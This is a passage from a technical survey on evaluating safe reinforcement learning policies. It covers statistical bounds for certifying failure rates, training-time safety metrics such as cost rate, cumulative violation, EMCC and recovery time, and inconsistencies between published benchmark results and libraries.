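An evaluator has to fix the number of episodes before testing. To show at 90% confidence that a policy fails in at most 5% of episodes, the evaluator needs 45 episodes with no failure or 77 with one. Extending the test to 77 episodes whenever the first 45 contain one failure gives the policy a second chance to pass, so a policy whose true failure rate is exactly 5% would pass 14.5% of the time instead of 10%.

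### Counting useless episodes as failures

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tests task completion and safety together, because a robot that never moves can have a low violation rate. An episode fails if the agent doesn't complete its task or its cost exceeds the limit, and the paper applies the Clopper-Pearson bound to the number of failed episodes. The test is meant for a buyer, such as a telecom operator, who receives a policy from a vendor and can observe its actions but not its workings.

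Counting per episode can show that a policy never completes the task safely, even when its average return and average cost are acceptable. For example, a robot might reach the goal only in the episodes where it drives through hazards and stay put in the rest.

GS and colleagues trained PPO, TRPO and their Lagrangian versions on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, ran each policy for 10,000 episodes, and required an upper bound of at most 5%. PPO and TRPO failed on safety everywhere. For the Lagrangian policies, the upper bounds were:

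| Task | Policy | Task failure | Safety failure | Either | Verdict on safety alone | Joint verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | PPO-Lagrangian | 1.9% | 80.6% | 81.8% | Fail | Fail |
| Ant | TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.0% | 0.04% | 1.0% | Pass | Pass |
| CarGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.8% | 4.2% | 14.5% | Pass | Fail |
| CarGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.0% | 3.4% | 5.1% | Pass | Fail |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 6.4% | 2.4% | 8.4% | Pass | Fail |
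| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.0% | 2.4% | 3.3% | Pass | Pass |

Three policies pass the safety test but fail the joint test of safety and task completion. The two PPO-Lagrangian policies would also fail a test of task completion alone. The third, TRPO-Lagrangian on CarGoal1, passes both separate tests. It fails the joint test because its safety failures and task failures almost never occur in the same episode, so its joint failure rate is nearly the sum of the two separate rates.

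The last verdict is close. The policy failed in 4.6% of episodes, which is below 5%, but GS and colleagues tested each policy under nine noise settings and made every bound more conservative to keep the overall confidence at 90%. Without that correction, the bound for the noise-free test would be about 4.9% and the policy would pass.

The choice of cost limit matters far more. The verdicts use a limit of 100, although the Lagrangian policies trained with a limit of 25, so "certified" for these policies means that the robot rarely exceeds four times its training limit. GS and colleagues also report bounds for TRPO-Lagrangian at other limits, averaged over nine settings with small perturbations. On PointGoal1, this average is 3.3% at a limit of 100, 20% at 50 and 47.5% at 25. On Ant, it rises from 3.2% at 100 to 79.5% at 25. These increases are expected, since the policies' mean costs were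 29 to 30.

A joint failure rate also counts a robot that stops halfway the same as one that spends the whole episode in a hazard. In most of PPO-Lagrangian's failures on PointGoal1, the robot stopped halfway, which many operators would prefer. Reporting all three rates, as GS and colleagues do, shows the difference.

They also bound the mean cost using Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that costs lie within a known range. The margin is the width of the range times $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$, where $\delta$ is the permitted error rate and $n$ is the number of episodes. Even with 10,000 episodes, costs between 0 and 1,000 give a margin of 15 after the correction for nine settings. The measured mean would therefore have to be 10 or less to prove that the true mean is at most 25. For return, the assumed range is wider and the margin is 300, so TRPO-Lagrangian's average return of 21.7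 on PointGoal1 guarantees only that the true mean is at least −278, which is useless. A failure rate is much easier to bound because each episode counts only as 0 or 1.

### Certifying a policy or evaluating an algorithm

GS and colleagues trained one policy per algorithm and task, all from the same seed. This is the right design for a buyer who will use only that policy. But although the table labels its rows by algorithm, its results don't show that TRPO-Lagrangian is reliable on PointGoal1, since a second seed might produce a policy that fails half the time.

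Pooling episodes from several runs doesn't solve this. Suppose an algorithm produces a perfect policy in three out of four training runs, and in the fourth a policy that fails in 40% of episodes. A newly trained policy then fails in 10% of episodes on average. If a researcher trains three policies and tests each for 100 episodes, all three are perfect with probability $0.75^3$, or 42%. The researcher then sees no failures in 300 episodes and calculates a 95% upper bound of 1.0%, which is below the true average of 10%. The bound is therefore wrong in at least 42% of such experiments, when a 95% bound should be wrong in at most 5%. The formula assumes 300 independent draws, but episodes from the same run share a policy and tend to succeed or fail together.

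*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same problem for tasks, using a sample of tasks from an unknown distribution to bound how a fixed policy will perform on a new one. Repeated episodes on one task are independent only conditional on that task, so a bound that pools them gives the sampled tasks too much weight. Standard bounds can guarantee the outcome of a single future episode only if the evaluator uses just one episode per task.

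The same argument applies to training runs. Bounding an algorithm's failure rate at 1% in this way would require 299 separately trained policies, each completing one test episode without a failure. Few people have the resources to train that many.

Schnitzer and colleagues get more out of the data by bounding the probability that the policy reaches a required average performance on a new task. They calculate a bound for each sampled task from its own episodes, then a second bound from the number of tasks that meet the requirement. A simplified version for training runs divides the 5% error rate between the two stages. If ten policies each complete 117 episodes without a failure, the researcher can conclude that each fails in at most 5% of episodes, with a 2.5% chance that this is wrong for at least one of the ten. The other 2.5% covers the choice of seeds and gives an upper bound of $1 -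 0.025^{1/10}$, or 31%, on the share of training runs that would produce a less reliable policy. With 95% confidence, then, at least 69% of new runs would produce a policy this reliable. More test episodes per policy would strengthen the claim about each policy, but only more runs can raise the 69% substantially.

A certificate also depends on the test conditions. With clean sensors, TRPO-Lagrangian's policy failed in 2.9% of PointGoal1 episodes. It failed in 39% when GS and colleagues added random noise to its observations, with a standard deviation of 5% of each sensor's range. Noise in its actions made almost no difference, even at twice that level. The original bound of 3.3% holds only for a robot whose sensors are as good as the simulator's. Schnitzer and colleagues leave the move from simulation to reality for future work, since their guarantee requires the new task to come from the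 same distribution as the tested ones.

### Rare failures and the search for hard cases

Ordinary testing takes a very large number of episodes when failures are rare but serious. Showing that a policy fails at most once in a million episodes takes about three million episodes without a failure. At 1,000 steps each, that is three billion steps, more than a quarter of the number Ray and colleagues used to train all 270 of their agents. This is feasible for one policy in a fast simulator but not on a physical robot.

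The alternative is to search deliberately for layouts or disturbances that make the policy fail. One failure found this way proves that the policy can fail, and may show engineers what to fix. It doesn't show how often the policy fails, because the search doesn't sample episodes at the rate they naturally occur. A search that finds no failures is weak evidence that the policy is safe, unless the search method is known to be good at finding them.

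The CORE-RL experiments illustrate that last point. GS and colleagues applied what they call adversarial perturbations, bounded at 0.06, to TRPO-Lagrangian's observations on PointGoal1, and the failure rate stayed at about 3%. Uniform random noise at a level of 0.05 raised it to 25%. An attacker who could choose any perturbation within a bound should do at least as much damage as random noise within it. Either the two kinds of noise use different scales or the attack was far weaker than the worst case, and either way the low failure rate is weak evidence of robustness.

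Importance sampling can estimate a policy's failure rate from a test that focuses on hard cases. The evaluator tests these cases more often than they naturally occur and gives each one less weight to compensate. For example, suppose one layout in 1,000 starts the robot in a ring of hazards, and the policy fails on half of these layouts and never on others. Its true failure rate is 0.05%. An ordinary test of 1,000 episodes contains one such layout on average, and its standard error is 0.07 percentage points, which is larger than the failure rate. If half of the test episodes use ringed layouts instead, these layouts are 500 times as common as they naturally are, so each gets a weight of 1/500. About 250 episodes fail, and dividing their total weight by 1,000 gives an estimate of 0.05%, with a standard error of 0.003 percentage points.

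This works only if the evaluator knows how common the hard cases are and has guessed correctly which ones are hard. If the policy also fails on an ordinary-looking layout, the new test is more likely to miss that failure because it includes the layout half as often as before.

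## Training records: harm done while the agent learns

A test of a frozen policy leaves out every collision that happened while the agent was learning, and these are real accidents when a robot learns among people. According to Ray and colleagues, some researchers before Safety Gym compared cost curves by eye and preferred the algorithm with fewer or smaller spikes, while others counted how often the agent entered an unsafe state. Ray and colleagues favour counting, and chose cost rate as their measure.

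### Cost rate

The cost rate $\rho_c$ is total training cost divided by the number of steps, so a run of 10 million steps with 250,000 unsafe ones has a cost rate of 0.025. If training episodes average $T$ steps, their mean cost is $\rho_c T$, which meets the cost limit $d$ when $\rho_c \le d/T$. With 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25, the cost rate can be at most 0.025.

Ray and colleagues call the choice to count all cost "potentially controversial", because they could have counted only the cost above the limit. They mainly argue that a lower cost rate means fewer unsafe things happened. Equal costs usually represent equal risk, whether they fall above or below the limit. Suppose one agent has a cost of 24 in each of 10,000 training episodes and another has none. Neither exceeds a limit of 25, but the first has taken 240,000 unsafe steps.

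In the Safety Gym results, averaged over 18 tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's constraint violation at the end of training was 2.6% of PPO's, but its cost rate was 24.5% of PPO's. CPO's cost rate was 64.6% of PPO's. Unlike the cost rate, the violation figure leaves out cost within the limit and cost from earlier in training.

Cost rate also allows comparisons between runs of different lengths, which total cost does not, since a longer run has more time to accumulate cost. Ray and colleagues admit that this works poorly when the lengths are very unequal, because averaging over a long run can hide early harm. Suppose an agent incurs a cost of 50,000 in its first million steps and 10,000 in each million after that. Its cost rate is 0.05 after one million steps and 0.014 after ten million. The rate has fallen from twice the permitted level to well below it, but the total cost has risen from 50,000 to 140,000,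 so anyone liable for the damage needs to know both.

They also acknowledge that the cost rate ignores when costs occur. A run whose cost swings wildly can have the same cost rate as a run with a constant cost per episode, although the unstable run is clearly less desirable. The other training metrics are mostly meant to capture what this average leaves out.

### Counting only the excess

Tomilin and colleagues take the option that Ray and colleagues rejected. For CRAX, they define cumulative violation as

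$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)} \int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\big(\hat C(t) - d,\ 0\big)\,dt ,$$

where $\hat C(t)$ is the policy's evaluated episodic cost after $t$ training steps, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$. A value of 0.5 means that the excess, averaged over training, was half the cost limit. Clipping at zero stops a safe period from cancelling an unsafe one, as in the regret measure without cancellations.

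They applied it to four algorithms on the eight Level 1 tasks and also measured reward efficiency, the area under the return curve relative to the best final return. P3O had the highest mean efficiency, at 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for the PID variant. It learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks. It also had the highest cumulative violation on every task except Point Circle, although on two of those tasks no method exceeded the limit. On Humanoid Velocity, P3O's average excess was more than the limit itself.

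Fast learning does not seem to require as much violation as P3O had. FOCOPS was the most efficient of the four methods on Reacher Reach, Point Goal and Point Push, and its cumulative violation was lower than P3O's on all three. But low violation can mean that the agent learned very little. On Humanoid Velocity, FOCOPS was the only method that stayed within the limit throughout training, but it barely learned to move.

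PPO-Lagrangian and the PID variant look similar at the end of training, but the PID variant had less cumulative violation on every task where either exceeded the limit, as the controller's designers intended.

Cumulative violation would count the 240,000 unsafe steps in the earlier example as zero. It can also miss a spike in cost between two evaluations, because the formula uses the policy's evaluated cost at points during training. And because it is based on episodic cost, it can understate harm in short episodes, which have little time to accumulate cost. In CRAX, an episode ends early if a robot such as the humanoid falls over. A humanoid that breaks the speed limit for 20 steps and falls at step 50 has an episodic cost of 20, so its excess is zero, even though it acted unsafely for 40% of the episode. Cost rate would show this because it divides cost by the number of steps. Neither metric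 counts the fall itself unless the cost function does. CRAX's Pathway task sensibly includes falling in its cost function.

### Consecutive unsafe steps

Two episodes with the same cost can differ in how their unsafe steps are arranged. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) illustrate this with two paths of similar total cost. The agent's longest unbroken stay in the forbidden zone is eight steps on one path and three on the other. They argue that a long stay is more harmful than a few brief ones. They also consider it less useful for learning, because an agent finds out where the boundary is by crossing it briefly and often.

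Their metric, expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), takes three calculations:

1. For each episode, find the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost, and divide it by the length of the episode.
2. For each rollout, meaning the batch of episodes that the agent collects between updates, keep the highest of these values.
3. Average over all the rollouts.

Eckel and colleagues calculate EMCC separately for each third of training, so that safe behavior near the end doesn't lower the value for a dangerous early period. They also report a CVaR version, which averages only the highest rollout values.

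Circle2D is a small task built to test the metric, with episodes of at most 50 steps. The agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a circle, but the centre lies inside a region that incurs a cost. At Level 0 the region is solid, so the agent bumps into it. At higher levels the agent can enter the region, and at Levels 2 and 3 the region has notches that can trap the agent in a good but suboptimal position. The test compared five algorithms with three seeds each and a cost limit of 5.

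At Level 0, only SAC-Lagrangian and SAC-LB had any runs that reached the best permitted area. At Level 1, SAC-LB, which replaces the Lagrange multiplier with a penalty that grows steeply near the limit, was the only algorithm that settled in that area without breaking the limit. No algorithm did so at Levels 2 and 3. These results concern where the agents ended up, so they show that the task is hard but don't test whether EMCC predicts harm or better learning. The study also covers three Safety-Gymnasium tasks (PointCircle1, PointGoal1 and HopperVelocity), with ten times as many training steps.

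EMCC may not compare algorithms fairly when they collect different numbers of episodes per epoch. On Circle2D, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO collected ten, while the three algorithms based on soft actor-critic collected one. If each epoch counts as a rollout, step 2 takes the worst of ten episodes for the first group and the only episode for the second. Suppose each episode has a 10% chance of containing an unbroken violation that lasts for 40% of the episode, and is otherwise clean. With one episode per rollout, EMCC is 0.04. With ten, 65% of rollouts contain at least one bad episode, so EMCC is 0.26, more than six times as high for the same behaviour.

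Dividing by episode length can give an episode that ends early a higher score than a long one with many more unsafe steps. A Hopper that exceeds its speed limit for ten steps and then falls at step 20 scores 0.5, while one that stays upright for 1,000 steps and exceeds the limit for 400 consecutive steps scores 0.4. EMCC also depends only on the longest violation, so further violations of the same length don't affect it, and a single safe step in the middle of a long violation can halve the score.

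### Recovery time and violation frequency

Violations can also last across many updates of the policy. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, introduce metrics for this together with a new algorithm. CSPO adds a correction to the Lagrangian method whenever the agent is over the limit, and adjusts its strength to how sharply cost responds to changes in the policy. They work with the average episodic cost in each training epoch:

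- Violation frequency is the fraction of epochs whose average cost exceeds $d$, not counting the first 30% of training.
- Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the average cost is back within the limit.
- Reward preservation measures how much of its return the agent keeps while it recovers. Without it, an algorithm could get an excellent recovery time by making the robot stop moving.

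Recovery time distinguishes one long violation from many short ones, which cost rate cannot do. Belouadah and colleagues compared 12 algorithms on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks and report that CSPO had consistently low violation frequency and fast recovery, though not the fastest on every task. To explain the exceptions, they sorted CSPO's violations by how sensitive the cost was to the policy. In the least sensitive 30%, recovery took an average of 3.6 epochs on Ant, 2.3 on Humanoid and 4.2 on HalfCheetah. In the most sensitive 30%, it took 5.3, 6.2 and 7.5 epochs, respectively. Reward preservation was between 0.99 and 1.04 throughout, so the agent lost almost no return while recovering.

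The slower recovery fits their explanation that CSPO deliberately takes smaller corrective steps where a large one might overshoot. But the breakdown covers only CSPO, so it doesn't show whether other algorithms slow down in the same places.

An average recovery time can improve when training gets worse. If a run has one violation that lasts 20 epochs, its mean recovery time is 20 epochs. If it also has 19 violations of one epoch each, the mean falls to 1.95. If a run is still over the limit when training ends, its last violation has no recovery time, and leaving that violation out may remove the worst one. Epochs also vary in length between studies. At 20,000 steps per epoch, a recovery time of five epochs means 100,000 steps under policies that are over the limit.

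The window matters just as much for violation frequency. Leaving out the first 30% of training makes sense when studying how steadily an algorithm stays within the limit once it has learned the basics. But for a robot that learns in the real world, that early period may matter most. Eckel and colleagues treat the first third of training as especially important because they expect most exploration to happen then.

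### How large the violations are

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, report the violation rate over all training episodes rather than over epochs. They also report the mean cost and the violation magnitude, which they define as the average excess over the limit in episodes that exceeded it. Their method sets the Lagrange multiplier with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), an engineering technique that estimates and cancels disturbances. It also tightens the limit gradually at the start of training.

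The violation rate, violation magnitude and mean cost often improve together. On RacecarGoal, where a simulated racing car has to reach goals, PPO with the PID multiplier broke the limit in 72% of training episodes, with a magnitude of 27.1 and a mean cost of 49.0. ADRC reduced these to 47%, 12.3 and 30.1. A violation rate of 47% would still be hard to accept outside a simulator.

On Swimmer, a task with a speed limit, the metrics conflict. Adding ADRC to TRPO lowered the violation rate from 35.4% to 11.3% and the mean cost from 22.5 to 20.8, but raised the magnitude of violations from 1.78 to 2.44. Multiplying the rate by the magnitude gives the excess per training episode, which fell from 0.63 to 0.28, so the agent did less harm beyond the limit.

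That conclusion depends on the stated definition of magnitude, and some of the published numbers are inconsistent with that definition. On CarButton, where the cost limit is 25, TRPO-Lagrangian has a violation rate of 74.2%, a magnitude of 21.9 and a mean cost of 44.8. If the magnitude is averaged only over violating episodes, the mean cost can be at most about $25 + 0.742 \times 21.9 = 41.3$, or roughly 42 after allowing for differences between the five runs, which is still below the reported 44.8. Averaging the magnitude over all episodes would make these numbers possible, but it can't explain the AntPush results. There, PPO-Lagrangian has a magnitude of 3.65 and a mean cost of only 0.61, and the average excess over all episodes can't be larger than the average cost.

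On Swimmer, the two definitions lead to opposite conclusions. If 1.78 and 2.44 are averages over all episodes, ADRC increased the excess by 37% and the average violation from 5.0 to 21.6. Reporting the mean excess over all episodes next to the violation rate, as Kwon and colleagues recommend, would prevent this confusion.

Averaging only over violating episodes can mislead. Suppose an agent has nine violations of magnitude 5 and one of magnitude 50, so the average magnitude is 9.5. If better training removes the nine small violations, the average rises to 50 even though the agent is strictly safer.

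### Two histories with the same total cost

An invented example shows how the metrics relate. Two agents each train for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps, with a cost limit of 25. They update after every episode, so an episode is also an epoch and a rollout. The steady agent has a cost of 20 in every episode. The other agent has one long spike, with a cost of 110 in each of episodes 11 to 20, and a cost of 10 in each of the other 90. Within each episode, the unsafe steps are consecutive.

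| Metric | Steady agent | Agent with a spike |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Cost rate | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Cumulative violation | 0 | 0.34 |
| EMCC, whole of training | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| EMCC, first third | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| EMCC, worst 10% of rollouts | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Violation rate, all episodes | 0% | 10% |
| Violation frequency, epochs after the first 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Violation magnitude, violating episodes only | No violations | 85 |
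| Mean excess, all episodes | 0 | 8.5 |
| Time to safety | No violations | 10 epochs |

Neither cost rate nor EMCC over all of training separates the two agents. EMCC equals cost rate when episodes have equal length, each rollout has one episode, and the unsafe steps in each episode are consecutive. The split into thirds and the tail version reveal the spike. EMCC is still the only metric in the table that depends on the order of steps within an episode. If the steady agent's 20 unsafe steps were 20 separate incursions, its EMCC would fall to 0.001 and every other entry would stay the same.

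Violation frequency does not count the spike because the spike ends before the window starts. If the spike happened in episodes 51 to 60, violation frequency would be 10/70, or 14%.

With a slightly lower limit of $d = 19$, the steady agent breaks the limit in every episode, so its violation rate is 100%, compared with 10% for the other agent. But its violation magnitude is 1, compared with 91, and its cumulative violation is 0.05, compared with 0.48. It never recovers, so its time to safety is undefined, and an average over completed recoveries would leave it out.

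As with the episode-level metrics, which agent did more harm depends on how the harm builds up. Cost rate is the right summary if every unsafe step does equal damage, but the agent with the spike is far worse if ten consecutive episodes with a cost of 110 would burn out a motor. A supervisor watching the robot might also have stopped that agent after its first bad episode, and total cost doesn't account for that possibility.

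### What the record leaves open about the final policy

By the end of training, the agent with the spike has a cost of 10 per episode, half the steady agent's. Its training record is worse on most of the metrics, but its latest policy appears safer. Training metrics combine the behaviour of many policies, most of which nobody will use.

The Swimmer results from Zhang and colleagues show that trained policies can break the limit more often than the agent did during training. With PPO and ADRC, 7.0% of episodes broke the limit during training, compared with 14.2% after it, even though mean cost was lower after training (16.8 compared with 18.3). A possible explanation is that early policies swim too slowly to break a speed limit, which would make the training record look safer than the final policy. With the PID multiplier, the violation rate was about 28% both during and after training. Neither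 table shows how much the runs varied, so chance may account for part of the difference with ADRC.

The end of the training record reflects the final policy better than earlier parts do, but it is still a poor substitute for a test. The policy keeps changing, and the agent usually chooses its actions partly at random to explore, whereas a test may use its average action. At 20,000 steps per epoch, each version of the policy also completes only about 20 full-length episodes before the next update, too few to rule out frequent violations even if all 20 are within the limit. Eckel and colleagues therefore report cost rate and EMCC for training, and measure return, cost and CVaR separately on 100 episodes run after training.

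## Comparing published papers and open evaluation suites

Some papers report an algorithm's final cost from the end of training and others from a separate test, but both label it "cost" in their tables. Readers often have only these tables to judge whether an algorithm works. Comparing them takes no computing power and can reveal disagreements that a single study would miss. But two papers usually differ in several ways, so the comparison rarely shows which one caused the disagreement.

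### One algorithm on one task

PPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 25 is a good test case because several groups have published results for it. One is in OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a documentation page that lists benchmark figures for 20 algorithms in the library.

| Source | Return | Mean cost | Training steps | Runs | What the figures average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoor and colleagues | 22.83 | 25.52 | 35 million | 10 | Last 5% of training |
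| OmniSafe | 12.96 | 25.80 | 10 million | Not stated with the results | Evaluation after training |
| Tetteh and Fleming | 10.2 | 55 | 1 million | 4 | 100 test episodes per policy, average action at each step |

Return falls by more than half and cost more than doubles from the first row to the last. A pass-or-fail table would hide this because all three costs are above 25.

Training length is the most obvious difference. The last 5% of a run by Spoor and colleagues is 1.75 million steps, more than an entire training run by Tetteh and Fleming. Results for other algorithms on the same task help test this explanation. Each cell below gives return, then cost. The column for Ji and colleagues uses SafePO, the algorithm library they released with Safety-Gymnasium.

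| Algorithm | OmniSafe | Ji and colleagues | Spoor and colleagues | Tetteh and Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 13.0 / 25.8 | 12.5 / 37.6 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 10.2 / 55 |
| PID variant | 8.4 / 25.7 | 8.2 / 26.3 | 24.7 / 30.8 | – |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.5 / 23.0 | 19.0 / 22.8 | – | 25.7 / 47 |
| FOCOPS | 15.0 / 33.7 | 14.8 / 33.0 | – | 25.4 / 52 |
| CPO | 20.5 / 28.8 | 20.5 / 27.4 | – | 2.9 / 19 |

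When Tetteh and Fleming trained TRPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, both had higher returns and much higher costs than in OmniSafe's results. The two algorithms' figures look like those of agents that ignore cost. OmniSafe lists a return of 27.2 and a cost of 45.9 for plain TRPO, and 25.4 and 55.7 for plain PPO. This suggests that the constraint had little effect within one million steps, which is consistent with the short training. PPO-Lagrangian fits this explanation less well, because it had the same cost as plain PPO but less than half the return. CPO doesn't fit it at all, because it incurred little cost and barely did the task.

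Spoor and colleagues used OmniSafe's code, so a different library can't explain why their returns are so much higher than OmniSafe's own. Luck is also an unlikely explanation, because the return rose for both algorithms, and nearly tripled for the PID variant. They trained 3.5 times as long, and they changed the update. Their agents follow the gradient

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,\nabla J_R \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,\beta\,\nabla J_C, \qquad \beta = \frac{\lVert \nabla J_R \rVert}{\lVert \nabla J_C \rVert},$$

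where $\nabla J_R$ and $\nabla J_C$ are the directions that raise return and cost fastest. The factor $\beta$ gives both directions the same length, so a multiplier of 1 weights them equally on every task. "PPO-Lagrangian" in their table is therefore a slightly different algorithm from the plain version, and their results can't separate the effect of this change from that of longer training.

The results from OmniSafe and from Ji and colleagues agree to within about 0.5 in return and 1.4 in cost on four of the five algorithms, though the two teams overlap, so this isn't fully independent confirmation. For PPO-Lagrangian, the returns also match, but the costs differ by 12. OmniSafe reports a cost of 25.80 ± 34.99. If 34.99 is the standard deviation of ten evaluations, as a caption elsewhere on the page suggests, the standard error is about 11 and the difference could easily be due to chance.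 Spoor and colleagues report 25.52 ± 0.56, but their ± describes averages over some 1,750 episodes per run, so it shouldn't be compared with OmniSafe's.

Testing methods may also matter. Tetteh and Fleming's policies took their average action, while the agents in the study by Spoor and colleagues still acted partly at random. Removing the randomness could lower the cost by helping a robot steer around hazards more precisely, or raise it by making the robot cut through them more directly. A few terrible episodes can't explain the cost of 55, because the other 90% of episodes still averaged 36. The number of steps between policy updates may also contribute. OmniSafe's example script uses 20,000 steps per update for a run of ten million steps, but its recommended setting for a run of one million is 2,048, which is only enough for about two full episodes.

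Two fairly easy checks would settle much of this. OmniSafe offers its raw training data for download, so anyone can look up PPO-Lagrangian's cost one million steps into a longer run. And if Spoor and colleagues saved their final policies, running each one for 100 episodes on the layouts that Tetteh and Fleming used would show how much the test method affects the results.

### When two libraries implement the same algorithm

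Ji and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. To check SafePO, they followed the original papers, compared their code line by line with established open-source versions, and then compared results on ten tasks at a cost limit of 25. Those versions included Safety-Starter-Agents, which OpenAI released with Safety Gym. The counts below come from the costs Ji and colleagues list.

| Algorithm | Tasks within the limit, SafePO | Tasks within the limit, Safety-Starter-Agents | Tasks where the verdict differs |
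|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 |

In 12 of 30 cases, then, whether the algorithm counts as safe depends on the library. On PointGoal1, for example, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 1.50 times the limit in SafePO and 0.77 times the limit in Safety-Starter-Agents. The best safe algorithm of the three on this task is TRPO-Lagrangian in SafePO and, by a small margin, PPO-Lagrangian in Safety-Starter-Agents. Some of these reversals are probably noise, since Ji and colleagues used only a few seeds and one of the costs was just 1% over the limit. Noise is a less convincing explanation for the difference in return on HumanoidVelocity, where PPO-Lagrangian earned 72% of PPO's return in SafePO and 7% in Safety-Starter-Agents.

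Ji and colleagues conclude that SafePO matches or outperforms the other implementations. They summarise each implementation by dividing its average return by its average cost, which gives PPO-Lagrangian 0.64 in SafePO and 0.41 in Safety-Starter-Agents. But an algorithm can also raise this ratio by cutting costs that were already within the limit. Clipping each task's excess over the limit at zero before averaging reverses the order, with SafePO's version exceeding the limit by 9% on average and the Safety-Starter-Agents version by 4%.

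A correct reimplementation should reproduce an algorithm's failures as well as its successes, so a large improvement over the published results is a reason to look for a difference in code or settings. A stricter check is to run both versions with the same settings and many seeds, and test whether the confidence interval for the difference lies within an acceptable range set beforehand.

OmniSafe's own check covers only four algorithms that ignore cost, and compares only their returns with those in Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3, two general-purpose libraries. It can't detect an error in how a constrained algorithm uses the cost. Even for these four algorithms, returns differ between the libraries. PPO's return on the Swimmer task was 113 in OmniSafe, 38 in Tianshou and 274 in Stable-Baselines3.

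The same page also lists the return of OmniSafe's PPO on HumanoidVelocity as 1,106 in the comparison with other libraries and 9,116 in the main results, which come from runs of ten million steps. The comparison probably used shorter runs, but its caption doesn't give their length.

### One collection of data, two sets of limits

Two recent papers on offline learning use the recorded episodes of the DSRL benchmark but score their policies at different cost limits. Su and colleagues average over three limits per task (20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium tasks). *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, which introduces the FOCAL method, uses a single limit of 10 for these tasks. Both papers report a "normalised cost" and call a policy safe if this cost is at most 1.

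If a policy has the same episodic cost $C$ whatever the limit, its normalised cost is $0.0292\,C$ averaged over the three limits and $0.1\,C$ under the single limit, which is 3.4 times as large. The ratio is the same for the Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive tasks, where one protocol uses limits of 10, 20 and 40 and the other uses 5.

Five earlier methods appear in both papers. The table shows their normalised costs on CarGoal1, where a simulated car has to reach goals among hazards, and the episodic costs calculated from them. For the three-limit protocol, the calculation assumes that cost was the same at every limit. BC is the imitation baseline that DSRL calls BC-All, and BCQ-Lag, CPQ and COptiDICE are other offline algorithms.

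| Method on CarGoal1 | Normalised cost, Su and colleagues | Implied episodic cost | Normalised cost, FOCAL paper | Episodic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 0.33 | 11 | 1.54 | 15 |
| CDT | 1.21 | 41 | 3.15 | 32 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.78 | 27 | 2.76 | 28 |
| CPQ | 1.42 | 49 | 4.93 | 49 |
| COptiDICE | 0.54 | 19 | 2.81 | 28 |

BC, BCQ-Lag and COptiDICE are safe in one paper and unsafe in the other. For BCQ-Lag, the change in limits can explain the whole difference, since a policy with a cost of about 27 would produce both figures. This doesn't prove that BCQ-Lag's cost stayed at 27, because costs of 15.6, 31.2 and 62.4 at limits of 20, 40 and 80 would also give an average of 0.78, and the policy would then stay within every limit.

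The two papers report different figures for baselines with the same names. Su and colleagues took some of their baselines from the DSRL implementation and others from the original authors' code. Most of the CarGoal1 figures are consistent with each paper having scored the baselines at its own limits, so neither seems to have compared a new method at one limit with old results at another. A reader who compares figures across the papers can still make that mistake. BCQ-Lag's 0.78 in one paper and FOCAL's 0.80 in the other are almost equal, but they correspond to episodic costs of about 27 and 8.

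Limits don't explain every discrepancy. BC never uses the limit, so its episodic cost should be about the same in both papers. The costs are close on AntVelocity (128 and 122) but not on HalfCheetahVelocity (449 and 179) or SwimmerVelocity (162 and 30). Different training settings or chance could be responsible, and chance can have a large effect with only 20 test episodes per policy. A new method could therefore look good or bad on SwimmerVelocity depending on which paper's BC result it is compared with.

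Some results can still be converted from one protocol to the other. FOCAL's training treats every step with a cost as a violation and never uses the limit, so the same policy can be used at any limit. FOCAL's episodic cost of 8 on CarGoal1 would give a normalised cost of 0.23 under the three looser limits. Its return on that task was 0.61, compared with 0.52 for the method by Su and colleagues. If both papers scale return in the same way, FOCAL did better on this task despite the stricter test. On SwimmerVelocity, FOCAL's return was 0.13, compared with 0.49 for the other method, but that comparison is inconclusive because the other method was allowed more cost.

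The headline claims are harder to compare because the papers use different sets of tasks. The method of Su and colleagues met the limit on 35 of 38 tasks, and two of its three failures were on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks CarCircle1 and CarCircle2. FOCAL met the limit on all 26 tasks in its paper, but those tasks did not include CarCircle1 or CarCircle2.

### What the suites fix

A suite can prevent such mismatches only if its rules cover the choices that change the result. The following conditions applied to the published results of four of the main suites.

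| Suite | Cost limit | Source of final cost | Seeds | Main scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | None prescribed, 25 in its baseline results | End of training | 3 | Return and violation relative to PPO, cost rate |
| Safety-Gymnasium with SafePO | 25 | Ten evaluation iterations | At least 3 | Return relative to PPO, cost divided by the limit |
| DSRL | Three per task | 20 test episodes per policy | 3 | Both scores averaged over the limits |
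| CRAX | 25 on every task | 128 test episodes | 10 | Number of wins, share of safe tasks |

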